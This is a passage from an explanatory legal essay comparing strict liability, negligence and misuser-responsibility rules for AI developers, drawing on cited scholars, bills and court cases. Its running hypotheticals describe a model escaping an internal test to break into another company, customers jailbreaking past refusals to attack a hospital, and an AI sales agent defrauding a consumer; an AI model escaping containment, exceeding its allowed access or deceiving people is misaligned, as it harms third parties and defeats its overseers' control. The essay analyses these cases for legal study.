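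A model that can break into computer networks looks like a better candidate. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), Keith Porcaro relies on developers' own reports that their models are quickly getting better at exploiting security flaws and that guardrails are possible but imperfect. He concludes that some risk remains whatever the developer does, as it does with blasting. He wrote in July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into several outside services during testing, and he cites reports that the company took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. Those facts also suggest carelessness, so they do not show that a careful developer would have had the same accident.

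Henson would change the strict liability test for AI by removing the factors about common usage and place, and adding the inability to foresee harm even with reasonable care. She would add this factor because developers often cannot predict what their models will do. But she also thinks that foreseeable harms may belong under negligence, so her version would favour a developer that had tested its model and knew what it could do. The existing test suits known dangers better, since blasters are strictly liable even though the danger of dynamite is well known.

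Existing law makes it harder to hold developers strictly liable, because courts generally apply the rule on abnormally dangerous activities to the person who carries on the activity, not to the company that sold him the means. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), the Oregon Supreme Court declined to treat the marketing of handguns as abnormally dangerous. An AI developer could likewise argue that it only supplies a tool, and that the dangerous activity is the customer's attack.

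This argument is stronger for open weights than for hosted models. Someone who downloads a model runs it himself, as a gun buyer fires the gun. The developer of a hosted model runs it every time the attacker sends a request, so the developer is more like a blasting contractor who takes orders from strangers. Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it could both be liable for all of the harm. If courts accepted that for hosted models but still treated releasing open weights as a sale, a developer that gave up all control of its model would be less exposed to strict liability than one that kept control. Weil avoids this result by treating training and release as the dangerous activity, regardless of who runs the model afterwards.

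The other difficulty is common usage. Under the second Restatement, an activity is common if most people, or many people in the community, regularly do it. The third Restatement explains that people tend to accept familiar risks and worry more about new ones. Driving kills many people, but almost everyone drives or rides in a car. Many people now use AI models too.

Whether the activity counts as common depends largely on how a court describes it. Many people use chatbots, but only a few companies train the most powerful models. Henson adds that the public can hardly have accepted the risks of AI when people often do not know they are dealing with it. She also notes that although flying is common, the second Restatement makes aircraft operators strictly liable for damage on the ground because people in their homes cannot protect themselves from a falling plane. Patients in a hospital under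 cyberattack are similarly unable to protect themselves.

A narrower rule would apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, and only to harm that comes from them. If a model can break into well-defended networks, its developer would be strictly liable for break-ins but not for bad cooking advice. Millions of people might use the same model to write emails without making the dangerous activity common. Courts already limit strict liability for wild animals in a similar way, generally requiring that the harm come from whatever makes the animal dangerous. However, what counts as abnormally dangerous would change over time. Once many developers sold models with the same ability, they could argue that it had become ordinary, even though it might be just as dangerous as before.

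Weil thinks courts could adopt strict liability without departing far from existing doctrine, but he does not expect them to, because judges will find it odd to class software with dynamite. A legislature could instead impose strict liability by statute. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. Developers would be strictly liable if a model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. For open-weight models, liability would cover reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release.

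The model bill has no exception for misuse, and the institute cites help with a biological weapon as an example of the harm it has in mind. But the bill does not require insurance, and it applies only to disasters so large that the developer may be unable to pay. It would not cover the smaller accidents that Weil's near-miss damages depend on.

Weil has worked on bills in Rhode Island and New York that take a different approach. According to Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, the bills would make a developer strictly liable when its model does something that would be a tort if a person did it, provided that no user or intermediary intended the result or could reasonably have anticipated it. This covers autonomous misbehaviour but not deliberate misuse. In his essays, Weil goes further, and his examples of harm that developers should pay for include harm from jailbroken models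 and terrorist attacks.

### The hospital example under strict liability

In version A, a customer gets around the refusals and attacks a hospital. On the full strict-liability view, the developer pays the injured patients however good its safeguards were. The patients still have to show that the model made a difference. If the attacker would have done the same damage with another tool, the developer owes them nothing.

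The developer would also argue that the customer's crime caused the harm. A supporter of strict liability would reply that criminal use is the main reason the capability is dangerous, so it would be strange to excuse the developer when a criminal uses it. A court could accept either argument, because the Restatement leaves open whether strict liability covers harm caused by a third person's intentional act. If the patients won, most states would let them collect the full amount from the developer, which could then try to recover a share from the customer, who probably could not pay.

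The bills would do less for these patients than the proposals in Weil's essays. The Rhode Island and New York bills would not help them, because the customer intended the attack. The model bill would apply only if disrupting one hospital counted as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or if the attack met another threshold.

The strict-liability view handles Version B, in which the model escapes from an internal test and breaks into another company, more easily. The developer was running the model itself, so it cannot claim to be a mere seller, and no customer committed a crime. It would have to pay even if it had built the test environment with great care. But the outside company may have lost only data and working time, and Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved this form of strict liability for risks of physical harm. If a court refused to compensate the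 company for those losses, a jury would also have no award to which it could add punitive damages, even if the escape had nearly caused something worse.

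## The case for a duty of reasonable care

Most legal scholars who have written about AI liability want a stricter rule than negligence, and Ramakrishnan defends negligence against them. He would also extend negligence law in two areas where people harmed by AI would otherwise struggle to win their cases. He worries mainly that under strict liability, a developer would pay for all the harm from its model but collect only part of the benefit, which would give it a reason to withhold abilities that do more good than harm.

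### Misuse of ordinary abilities

Ramakrishnan gives two examples of misuse. In one, a model teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into databases and steals the money in somebody's cryptocurrency wallet. In the other, a model makes bulk e-mail so easy to send that a criminal can infect far more computers with malicious software. A developer that was strictly liable for every misuse would have to pay in both cases, even though it had only made a good programming tutor or e-mail tool. He expects virtually every court to reject that result.

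Careless customers raise a similar problem. In another of his examples, a university fine-tunes a copy of a model's weights to diagnose rare diseases, but does it badly, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. The university may well be liable. If the original developer also had to pay, despite having no reason to distrust the university, it might stop supplying models for medical work. It would also find insurance hard to get, because nobody can list all the ways people might misuse or modify a general-purpose model.

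The examples are a weaker objection to the narrower rule, which covers only abnormally dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan agrees that designing new pathogens is abnormally dangerous and that sending e-mail efficiently is not. The cases in between are harder to classify. Even if everyone agrees that the ability to attack a power company without human help is abnormally dangerous, it is unclear whether the ability to find flaws in complicated code, or in simple code, is too. He thinks these abilities differ mainly in how much harm they are likely to cause, which a court would consider in a negligence case anyway.

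That is a difficulty, but legislators often draw somewhat arbitrary lines through risks that vary by degree, as they do with speed limits. A developer may also prefer a line it knows in advance to a jury's judgment afterwards. Ramakrishnan is more persuasive when he argues that once many models can attack computer systems, releasing another one with open weights might help defenders more than attackers. He calls this an open empirical question, and a court applying strict liability would have no reason to consider it.

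### How knowledge changes what care requires

The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known formula for reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was away, and the court had to consider whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Hand compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Omitting the precaution is negligent if B < P × L. Since most precautions only make an accident less likely, P is best understood as the reduction in probability that the precaution brings.

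Juries do not normally see this formula. Under the standard California instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. But the formula helps explain how a test result can change what a developer has to do.

In version A, a customer attacks a hospital. Suppose the attack would cost $100 million, and that for $2 million a year the developer could install a filter that catches requests for help with attacks. (All figures are invented.) The developer's tests show that the filter would cut the yearly chance of an attack from 5 percent to 1 percent. It would therefore prevent 0.04 × $100 million, or $4 million, of expected harm a year. That is twice what the filter costs, so leaving it out is negligent.

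Now suppose the developer reasonably believed that the chance was only 0.5 percent without the filter and 0.1 percent with it. The filter would then prevent an expected $400,000 of harm a year, and negligence law would not require the developer to spend $2 million on it. If an attack happened anyway, the patients could not win a negligence claim based on the missing filter, even if the estimate turned out to be wrong. But the belief has to be reasonable, so a developer that skipped tests any careful company would have run cannot rely on its low estimate.

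Under the scienter rule, an owner who knows that his dog bites people pays for later bites however carefully he keeps it. Under a duty of reasonable care, a developer that learns of a danger has to take more precautions. But if it installs the filter and does everything else that reasonable care requires, it does not pay when the remaining 1 percent chance comes true, and the hospital and its patients bear the loss.

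### Benefits to people who do not pay for them

Suppose the filter also stops security researchers from using the model to find and repair flaws, work worth $3 million a year to hospitals and other organisations that pay the developer nothing for it. Economists call these externalized benefits. Counting the lost repairs, the filter costs society $5 million a year and prevents $4 million of harm. A court that took the researchers' work into account would not require the filter.

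A strictly liable developer would install a safeguard that costs it $2 million and avoids $4 million in expected damages, even if other people lost $3 million as a result. Ramakrishnan thinks developers would make many choices like this. For example, they have to decide how freely a model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If a developer had to pay whenever someone used the answer to hurt themselves, it would probably train the model to say too little.

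The standard reply, which the economist Steven Shavell made in a 2018 article that Ramakrishnan quotes, is that the right answer in principle is to combine strict liability with subsidies, so that whoever does something risky pays for the harm and is rewarded for the benefits. Weil's grants and prizes would serve the same purpose. In the example, the government could pay the developer $3 million a year for the researchers' work. The developer would then leave the filter out, because doing so would bring in $3 million and save $2 million, while adding only $4 million in expected damages.

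Ramakrishnan answers that the subsidy would work only if it were tied to that particular ability. A developer that received $50 million simply for making useful models would keep the money and still install the filter, because the filter would save it money. A scheme detailed enough to avoid this would take a great deal of expertise to run, and he does not expect a legislature to pass one soon. He thinks courts should not choose a liability rule that depends on such a scheme until a legislature passes one.

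He is right about general subsidies. But under negligence, a jury applying the Hand formula properly would also have to estimate the $3 million value of the researchers' work. The jury would have an easier task, because it would judge only one decision, after an accident and with evidence from both sides, while a subsidy office would have to make the estimate in advance for every ability that a developer might restrict.

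The example also assumes that the developer must filter everyone or no one. If it could verify the researchers' identities for another $500,000 a year, and lose only $500,000 worth of their work, the total cost would be $3 million. The filter would again be worth installing, and negligence law would require it.

Some people will still find it unfair that the hospital bears the risk so that others can benefit. In the example without identity checks, the hospital faces an expected loss of $5 million a year and has no claim. Ramakrishnan mostly sets aside fairness between the victim and the developer. He argues that the total harm and benefit may matter far more when an activity could cause a catastrophe, and that people disagree morally about when a careful person should pay.

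Negligence has the same drawback as strict liability, though to a lesser degree, because juries make mistakes and lawsuits cost money even when the developer wins. Ramakrishnan proposes that judges dismiss some claims early by ruling that the defendant owed no duty. Courts have done this for car dealers, who do not have to check that their customers have valid driving licences. He admits that nobody knows how much misuse developers should be liable for under negligence, but he rejects the view that they should be liable for none. This flexibility is a risk for the patients in version A, because a judge worried about discouraging useful models might dismiss their claim before a jury heard it.

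### Whether releasing a model can be careless

Weil's main criticism of negligence was that courts look at how a developer released its model and rarely at whether it should have released it. Ramakrishnan disagrees. He accepts that courts ignore some risky choices, such as a lorry driver's decision to take a longer route because it is prettier. But he says this is partly because people generally accept the ordinary risks of driving, whereas they have not accepted the release of AI systems that might do serious and unpredictable harm.

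He also cites cases in which judges considered whether the defendant should have gone ahead at all. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. (She lost, because the risk was so small.)

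These cases show that a court can treat release as negligent, but not that courts often will. Unlike a drug that nobody should take, a model that can break into networks may also help millions of people with their work. Ramakrishnan himself notes that judges may refuse to let a jury decide whether merely making a product was negligent. He found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by arguing that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have instead said that they took reasonable precautions. However, the suits he discusses are largely about chatbots and suicide, so they are weak evidence of how a court would treat hacking.

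The legal scholar Bryan Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, also prefers negligence, because it directs attention to the people who build AI systems. He argues that strict liability encourages developers to use what they know about preventing harm, but merely penalizes them when they do not know how to prevent it at reasonable cost. He concedes that critics who think AI is not ready for public release should prefer strict liability.

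### When the developer cannot pay

Strict liability gives a developer little reason to reduce harms that would bankrupt it anyway. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives it more reason, because a developer can escape liability altogether by being careful. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets, a possible catastrophe that would cost $200 billion, and a choice of three safety programmes. The first three columns of the table give his figures, and the last two are calculated from them.

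| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to everyone | Developer's expected loss if liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme is clearly best for society, but a strictly liable developer would choose the basic one. The basic programme costs $10 million plus an expected loss of $50 million, for a total of $60 million, compared with $75 million for the advanced programme and $205 million for the comprehensive one. Under negligence, the developer would choose the advanced programme if a court would accept it as reasonable care, because it would then spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is less than the $60 million total for the basic programme.

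But the Hand formula would require the comprehensive programme, which costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm. If the court insisted on it, a developer that cared only about money would go back to the basic programme and risk bankruptcy, because $60 million is still much less than $200 million. Negligence liability therefore improves the developer's incentives only up to a point, and Ramakrishnan accepts that they depend on how closely the court's standard of care follows the reduction in risk. He also expects negligence liability to give the company's lawyers more influence, because they can tell its managers that better testing and safeguards offer some protection from ruin.

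### Theft, internal use and open weights

Another advantage of negligence is that it does not depend on a sale. Products liability covers only products that a company sells or otherwise distributes, and Ramakrishnan gives several examples of harm that this would leave out:

- A developer stores a model's weights carelessly, and an employee steals them and uses the model to kill people.
- A foreign adversary intercepts the weights on their way to a government safety test.
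- A developer gives an unreleased model to an outside tester without checking the tester properly, and someone working there steals it.

In each case the developer could be liable in negligence if it failed to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which the Florida Supreme Court recognised that whoever holds anthrax has a duty to guard against somebody stealing it and using it to kill. Anthrax is a good comparison for a model with a dangerous capability because the complaint is about the security around the anthrax, not a defect in the anthrax itself.

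Negligence also covers models that a developer uses but doesn't release. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has an unreleased model advertise its other products on message boards. There the model confirms a man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks his brother. The developer never sold or distributed the model, but it may still have been careless in letting the model talk to strangers. Weil's version of strict liability could also cover some of these cases, since he treats training itself as a dangerous activity.

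Products liability might apply to open weights if the company released them for commercial reasons, but almost certainly would not if it had no commercial motive. Under negligence law, the motive does not decide whether the developer owes a duty. A court can weigh the benefits of open research against the fact that nobody can monitor or recall the copies.

Open release also makes it harder for a victim to prove which model an attacker used, because a hosted service can keep logs, whereas an attacker can run a downloaded model without them. Under either rule, this gives developers a perverse incentive to choose open release, even though it is riskier. But under negligence, a developer that chose it without a good reason would be more likely to lose if the victim did trace the attack.

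With hosted models, much of the danger comes from what the developer's staff do after release. In version A, the monitoring system might have flagged the attacker's account and an employee looked at it and did nothing. It would be strange to call the model defective because an employee made a mistake. In a negligence case, the jury could consider whether the developer had enough trained people checking the warnings.

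### Industry custom and professional standards

A developer will often defend itself by showing that it did what its competitors do. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which Learned Hand decided for a federal appeals court in 1932. Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their crews missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time. Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a new precaution, and courts decide what care requires.

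Choi likewise says that an AI developer's compliance with industry standards is not enough if the whole industry lags behind. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts usually treat compliance with regulations in a similar way, as necessary but not sufficient, unless the legislature has said otherwise. So if a developer's own tests show that the usual refusals fail against simple jailbreaks, it cannot win just by proving that everyone else relies on them.

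This partly answers Weil's objection that a developer could follow every best practice and owe nothing. But Choi adds that a court would not expect developers to adopt new research that is not yet well established in practice. For a new dangerous capability, the only safeguards that work may come from such research. The victim would then have to argue that the developer should have waited, which again means persuading a court that release itself was careless.

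Courts judge doctors and lawyers by the established customs of their profession rather than by ordinary reasonable care. If a profession has several schools of thought, a practitioner who follows a minority school meets the standard, even if the others strongly disagree. Choi thinks this standard arguably suits AI better than ordinary reasonable care, because methods are changing quickly and experts often cannot agree on how to measure safety. Ramakrishnan notes that Chinmayi Sharma's *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) also proposes a professional standard modelled on medicine.

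Choi does not think this would let the industry regulate itself. Experts would have to testify about what developers actually do, which would make more of it public, and developers would still be liable for obviously unacceptable practices. He suggests compiling a list of the worst practices, as some organisations have done for cybersecurity.

But a customary standard would give up much of what *The T.J. Hooper* achieved. If all the leading developers released models they knew had weak safeguards, a court might have to accept that as the custom. Patients usually choose their doctor, whereas the hospital in version A had no dealings with the developer. It is hard to see why a few competing companies should set the standard of care they owe to strangers. The case for deferring to them is stronger on technical details, such as which of two respectable testing methods to use, than on whether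 a known danger is acceptable.

### Two changes to negligence law

Ramakrishnan's first change would widen the duty of care to help victims like the consumer defrauded by an AI sales agent. Negligence law seldom covers purely financial losses unless the two sides had a special relationship. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused a negligence claim by a lender that had relied on a carelessly prepared audit. Ramakrishnan also imagines a stock trader whose escaped parrot repeats things that sound like investment tips. Someone who lost money by following them could not sue the parrot's owner. Under existing law, the defrauded consumer could not sue the sales agent's developer either, and Ramakrishnan thinks the law should allow it.

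He would give developers a duty to take care not to release models that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them. This would cover a model that commits fraud, or a shop's security system that unreasonably locks in an innocent customer. He limits the duty to the model's own behaviour because a general duty to prevent fraud could expose a programming teacher to a lawsuit whenever a former pupil became a fraudster. One of his justifications is that many developers have promised governments to guard against such behaviour, and governments may have regulated them less as a result. He admits that this stretches the usual rule, which protects the people who relied on the promise themselves.

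The wider duty would help most with autonomous misbehaviour. In version B, the model's break-in at the outside company would be a crime if a person did it, so the company could sue over its lost data and working time if the developer had contained the test carelessly. In version A, a clinic that lost only its fees would seem to have a better claim if the model carried out the attack itself than if it only explained to the customer how to do it.

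The second change would make carelessness easier to prove. Ramakrishnan would let a victim reach a jury by showing that the model clearly malfunctioned, without evidence of what the developer did wrong. This builds on the old doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto someone in the street, a jury may infer that someone in the warehouse was careless. Ramakrishnan thinks a jury should be able to make a similar inference about the developer of a chatbot that encourages a child to kill himself. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Under either version, the developer could still win by showing that it took reasonable care.

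Much depends on what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests several possible tests, including whether a person who behaved the same way would have committed an intentional tort or crime, whether the behaviour violates society's clear expectations of safety, and whether it goes against the developer's specific intentions. Under the last test, a model that helps attack a hospital after its developer trained it to refuse might count as malfunctioning, which would make it much easier for the patients in version A to reach a jury. But the inference of carelessness is weaker in that case than when a barrel falls out of a window, because barrels seldom fall unless someone was careless, while jailbreaks can succeed even against careful developers.

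Another worry is that victims who do not need evidence about the developer's conduct will not look for it, so the public will learn less about AI companies. Ramakrishnan replies that they will still look, because evidence of recklessness can lead to punitive damages. His example is the lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after an OpenAI chatbot allegedly encouraged him. The complaint alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, while the company says it tested the model thoroughly. Ramakrishnan is more concerned that fear of lawsuits will discourage developers from testing at all, which is partly why he also wants regulation.

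Neither change would remove the need to prove causation. The patients in version A would have to show that a reasonable precaution would have prevented their injuries, and Weil thinks this will often be difficult because nobody can trace what happens inside a model. Ramakrishnan replies that courts are often lenient about causation when the carelessness is clear. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not try to rescue a sailor who had fallen overboard and was last seen more than five hours earlier. No one could show that a search would have saved him, but the court made the defendant pay full damages. If a developer had left out a filter that its own tests showed was worth installing, a court might be similarly lenient about whether the filter would have stopped this particular attacker.

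## The case for holding the misuser responsible

Under either negligence or strict liability, a developer may have to pay for an attack that somebody else planned and carried out. Some AI companies and researchers object that the attacker should answer for the attack, and that a company that makes a general-purpose model should owe strangers little or no duty to prevent it. The most extreme version of this view recognises no duty at all, while milder versions make exceptions, for example if the developer knows that a particular customer is a criminal.

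### Motors, pencils and AI models

Andrew Ng made the best-known argument for this view in *Time* magazine, during the debate over SB 1047. The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* quotes his comparison of an AI model to an electric motor. The same motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use it in a bomb. Ng wrote that "it makes more sense to regulate a blender, rather than its motor."

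He argues partly that the person who builds the bomb chose to do so. The rest of his argument resembles Ramakrishnan's point that developers of general-purpose models cannot foresee every misuse and so struggle to get insurance.

These points are weaker once a developer's tests have found a specific danger. A developer that has watched its model break into a test network can take precautions against that misuse without foreseeing every other one. Developers also already train models to refuse some requests, whereas nobody can build a motor that works in blenders but not in bombs.

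Meta raised a different objection to SB 1047, which was that the bill started with the company that trained the model even though there were "many different actors involved". One firm may train a model, a second adapt it and a third sell an app based on it, and the harm may come from something the second firm did. The Argument accepts this for a user who retrains a model on his own computer, but replies that nearly everyone uses AI through a website or app that the developer controls. That is true of ordinary users, but a serious attacker has good reason to prefer a model that nobody is monitoring.

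Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, is more worried about lost innovation. He points out that COVID vaccines, rocket launches, phone masts and social media developed in the United States with some protection from lawsuits, and he fears that tort liability could bring the software industry's growth "to a dramatic halt." But some of these industries have other obligations to strangers. A US launch company, for example, must have a federal licence and insure against claims from people on the ground.

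Ball thinks AI developers should bear some liability, and he doubts that they could escape it altogether. He suggests that AI systems could negotiate a contract with each business customer that sets out who pays for which losses. A developer might offer a florist generous cover and a hospital much less. In return for taking part, developers would get a shield from tort claims. He says the scheme would probably not be enough for catastrophic risks.

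One reader commented that the debate is mainly about injured people who have no contract with the developer. Ball does allow for contracts that compensate bystanders, and for legislators to set minimum terms. Without such terms, the shield would take away the hospital's claim in version A and give it nothing in return. Legislators who set them would decide what developers owe to strangers, much as courts do now.

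### Ordinary sales and component parts

Supporters of this view can draw on judges' power to dismiss a negligence claim early by finding that the defendant owed no duty. Comment h to section 19 of the third Restatement explains when this may be appropriate. Many normal activities make other people's bad behaviour a little more likely, such as putting up an eye-catching roadside display that may distract some drivers. The comment calls it "troublesome" to let juries decide, without any review by a judge, whether a shop should have screened the people who bought its cars or guns.

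A developer could argue that a general-purpose model is like a car, useful to millions of people but dangerous when a few misuse it. But the comment only tells judges to look at the policy arguments first, and Section 19 itself says that conduct can be careless because it foreseeably allows someone else to do wrong. A judge might also see a difference between selling an ordinary car and offering the public a model after finding that it can break into networks.

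Cases on component parts help developers more. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the family of a man who had served on a US warship and died of a cancer caused by asbestos sued companies that made the ship's pumps and valves. The asbestos was in materials that other companies had supplied for use with that equipment. The California Supreme Court rejected the strict liability and negligence claims, partly because it doubted that manufacturers could insure against the hazards of every product that might be used with theirs.

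This is close to Ng's argument about the motor. However, the court made an exception for a manufacturer whose own product contributed substantially to the harm. If a customer builds a badly designed medical app on a sound model, the developer looks like the valve maker, but if the harm comes from the model's own ability to find and exploit software flaws, the exception seems to apply. The US Supreme Court was stricter with manufacturers in *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), a similar maritime case, holding that they must sometimes warn about dangerous parts that their equipment requires, even if another company makes those parts.

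### Gun makers

American gun makers already have much of the protection that Ng wants for AI developers. According to the law firm Wiley Rein, Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act in 2005 after a series of lawsuits against gun companies over shootings. The Act bars most suits against makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. Victims can still sue over a defective design, but if someone fired the gun in a deliberate crime, the Act treats the crime as the only proximate cause of the injury.

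Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) describes one exception, for companies that knowingly break a law on selling or marketing guns and cause harm by doing so. Mexico relied on it when it sued seven American manufacturers, claiming they had failed to take reasonable care to keep their guns from drug cartels and had aided illegal sales by dealers. All nine justices ruled against Mexico in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025).

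The Court had little doubt that some dealers sold guns illegally and that the manufacturers knew it. But the manufacturers sold to wholesalers, who sold to the dealers, and Mexico had not identified which dealers were breaking the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) quotes Justice Kagan, who wrote that a manufacturer is "not an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" that it fails to control. Amy Howe reports that Justice Jackson said in a separate opinion that Mexico was complaining about practices that "legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit."

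AI developers have no such statute. The 2005 Act shows that Congress can make the misuser solely responsible, and that the gun industry did not trust courts everywhere to reach that result under ordinary tort law. Congress might find it hard to do the same for AI. In a poll by The Argument, 79 percent of respondents said companies should definitely or probably be liable when people are harmed by following a chatbot's advice, although that question was not about crimes by users.

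Gun makers had won some cases without the Act. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that manufacturers did not owe shooting victims a duty of care in marketing and distributing handguns. The court emphasised how many companies stood between the manufacturer and the gunman. It left open the possibility of a duty if a manufacturer knew, or had reason to know, that particular distributors were supplying criminals.

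### Knowingly serving a wrongdoer

A person who helps someone else commit a wrong can be liable for aiding and abetting it. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an antiterrorism statute. They argued that the companies knew the group was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and did too little to stop it. The U.S. Supreme Court (2023) rejected the claim. It required conscious and culpable participation in the attack, because otherwise "ordinary merchants could become liable for any misuse of their goods and services."

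The Court contrasted the platforms with Linda Hamilton, whose partner killed a man during a burglary. An earlier court had held her liable for the death, although she was not there, because she had knowingly helped turn the proceeds of his burglaries into usable money. The Court also explained that the less help a defendant gave, the stronger the evidence of knowledge and intent must be. A model that writes an attacker's code helps much more directly than a website that hosts a recruitment video, so the patients in version A might need less evidence of what the developer knew. Even so, it would be difficult to show that a developer consciously took part in an attack that it had trained its model to refuse to help with.

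The Court went further in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox provided internet connections to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for Sony and other music businesses sent Cox 163,148 notices linking particular connections to illegal copying. Cox issued warnings and suspended some accounts. It cut off only 32 subscribers for copying, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

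The Supreme Court ruled for Cox. Seven justices held that a service provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or sold a service with no substantial lawful use. Knowing that customers will infringe is not enough. Ochoa (2026) writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seems to have abandoned an older test, under which a provider was liable if it knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it.

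Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule was too narrow. She wrote that Cox could now safely sell a connection to a customer who announced that his previous provider had dropped him for piracy. She would have kept ordinary aiding-and-abetting liability, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. For example, someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot someone, could be liable even if he didn't want anyone shot. She still would not have held Cox liable, because the notices identified a connection and not the person using it.

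If courts applied the majority's rule to AI, a developer could keep serving a customer it knew was a hacker, as long as it did not encourage him and the model had substantial lawful uses. It is unclear whether courts would do so. The majority relied on earlier copyright cases and was reluctant to expand a kind of liability that Congress had not written into the Copyright Act, whereas state judges developed negligence law themselves.

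The patients would also be suing for negligence rather than for aiding and abetting. They would seek to hold the developer liable for its own carelessness, not for another person's wrong, and would not need to prove that it meant to help. The Supreme Court said in *Twitter* that failing to act can be culpable if the defendant had an independent duty to act. The patients would argue that the developer had such a duty, and neither *Twitter* nor *Cox* settles whether it did.

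### When a crime breaks the causal link

Even if the developer owed a duty, it could argue that the attack was an intervening act. The Kentucky case *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad Co.* (1910) shows how well this defence could work. A derailed tank car spilled petrol into a street, and a man ignited it with a match. He claimed that he was lighting a cigar, but other witnesses suggested that he had started the fire on purpose. The court said the railway could be liable if the man had been careless, but not if he had acted maliciously, because the railway had no reason to expect a crime.

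Modern US courts are less likely to excuse a defendant just because someone else acted deliberately. Under section 449 of the second Restatement, a crime does not relieve the defendant of liability if the likelihood of that crime was part of what made his conduct careless. For example, in the English case of *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a customer's house empty and unlocked for about two hours, and a thief took a diamond bracelet. The decorator had to pay, because preventing theft was the main reason to lock the door.

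A filter for hacking requests serves much the same purpose as the lock. If the developer was careless to leave it out, the hacker's misuse is a weak defence. But this reasoning applies only if the developer had a duty to guard against hackers. If a judge has already ruled that it had no such duty, section 449 does not help the patients.

English courts are more reluctant to find such a duty, and the decorator's contract with the householder counted against him. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), young people broke into an empty cinema and started a fire that damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the cinema's owner was not liable. People had tried to start fires there before, but nobody had told the owner. A developer with detailed reports of people jailbreaking its model would be in a weaker position than the cinema's owner.

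### Customers known to be dangerous

A supplier can be liable for negligent entrustment if he gives a dangerous thing to someone he knows, or has reason to know, is likely to misuse it. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a shop sold a rifle to a man so drunk that the clerk filled in the form for him. The man shot his former girlfriend and left her paralysed, and the Florida Supreme Court held that she could sue the shop. Even the 2005 gun statute preserves claims like hers against sellers.

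This rule fits a limited-duty view quite well. A developer would not have to investigate every customer, but it would have to stop serving one whose account showed clear signs of an attack. The rule is less useful against a new customer who gives a false name and asks innocent-looking questions. The rule traditionally applies to physical objects, so a court would have to decide whether it covers access to a hosted model.

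A defendant may also have a duty to control a dangerous person. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), three officers took a group of young offenders to an island in Poole Harbour and, according to the claim, went to bed and left them unsupervised. Seven of the offenders damaged a yacht while trying to escape. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care, because the officers were in charge of the offenders and damage to nearby boats was an obvious risk.

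Developers do not have custody of their customers. They can control only what a customer does with the model, and cannot stop the customer from attacking a hospital by other means. *Dorset Yacht* therefore supports, at most, a duty to withdraw or restrict access.

### Control over a hosted model

A gun maker usually has no contact with a gun after selling it, and does not know where it is, who has it or whom it is being pointed at. The developer of a hosted model, however, runs the model for every request and can cut off a customer. A better comparison might be a shooting range that rents out guns and has staff watching the customers.

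Several of the reasons courts gave for protecting other companies do not apply to an AI developer that has a record of the whole conversation in which a customer planned an attack. The manufacturers in the Mexico case did not deal directly with the dealers. The Supreme Court noted that Cox could not tell one user of a connection from another or directly control what they did.

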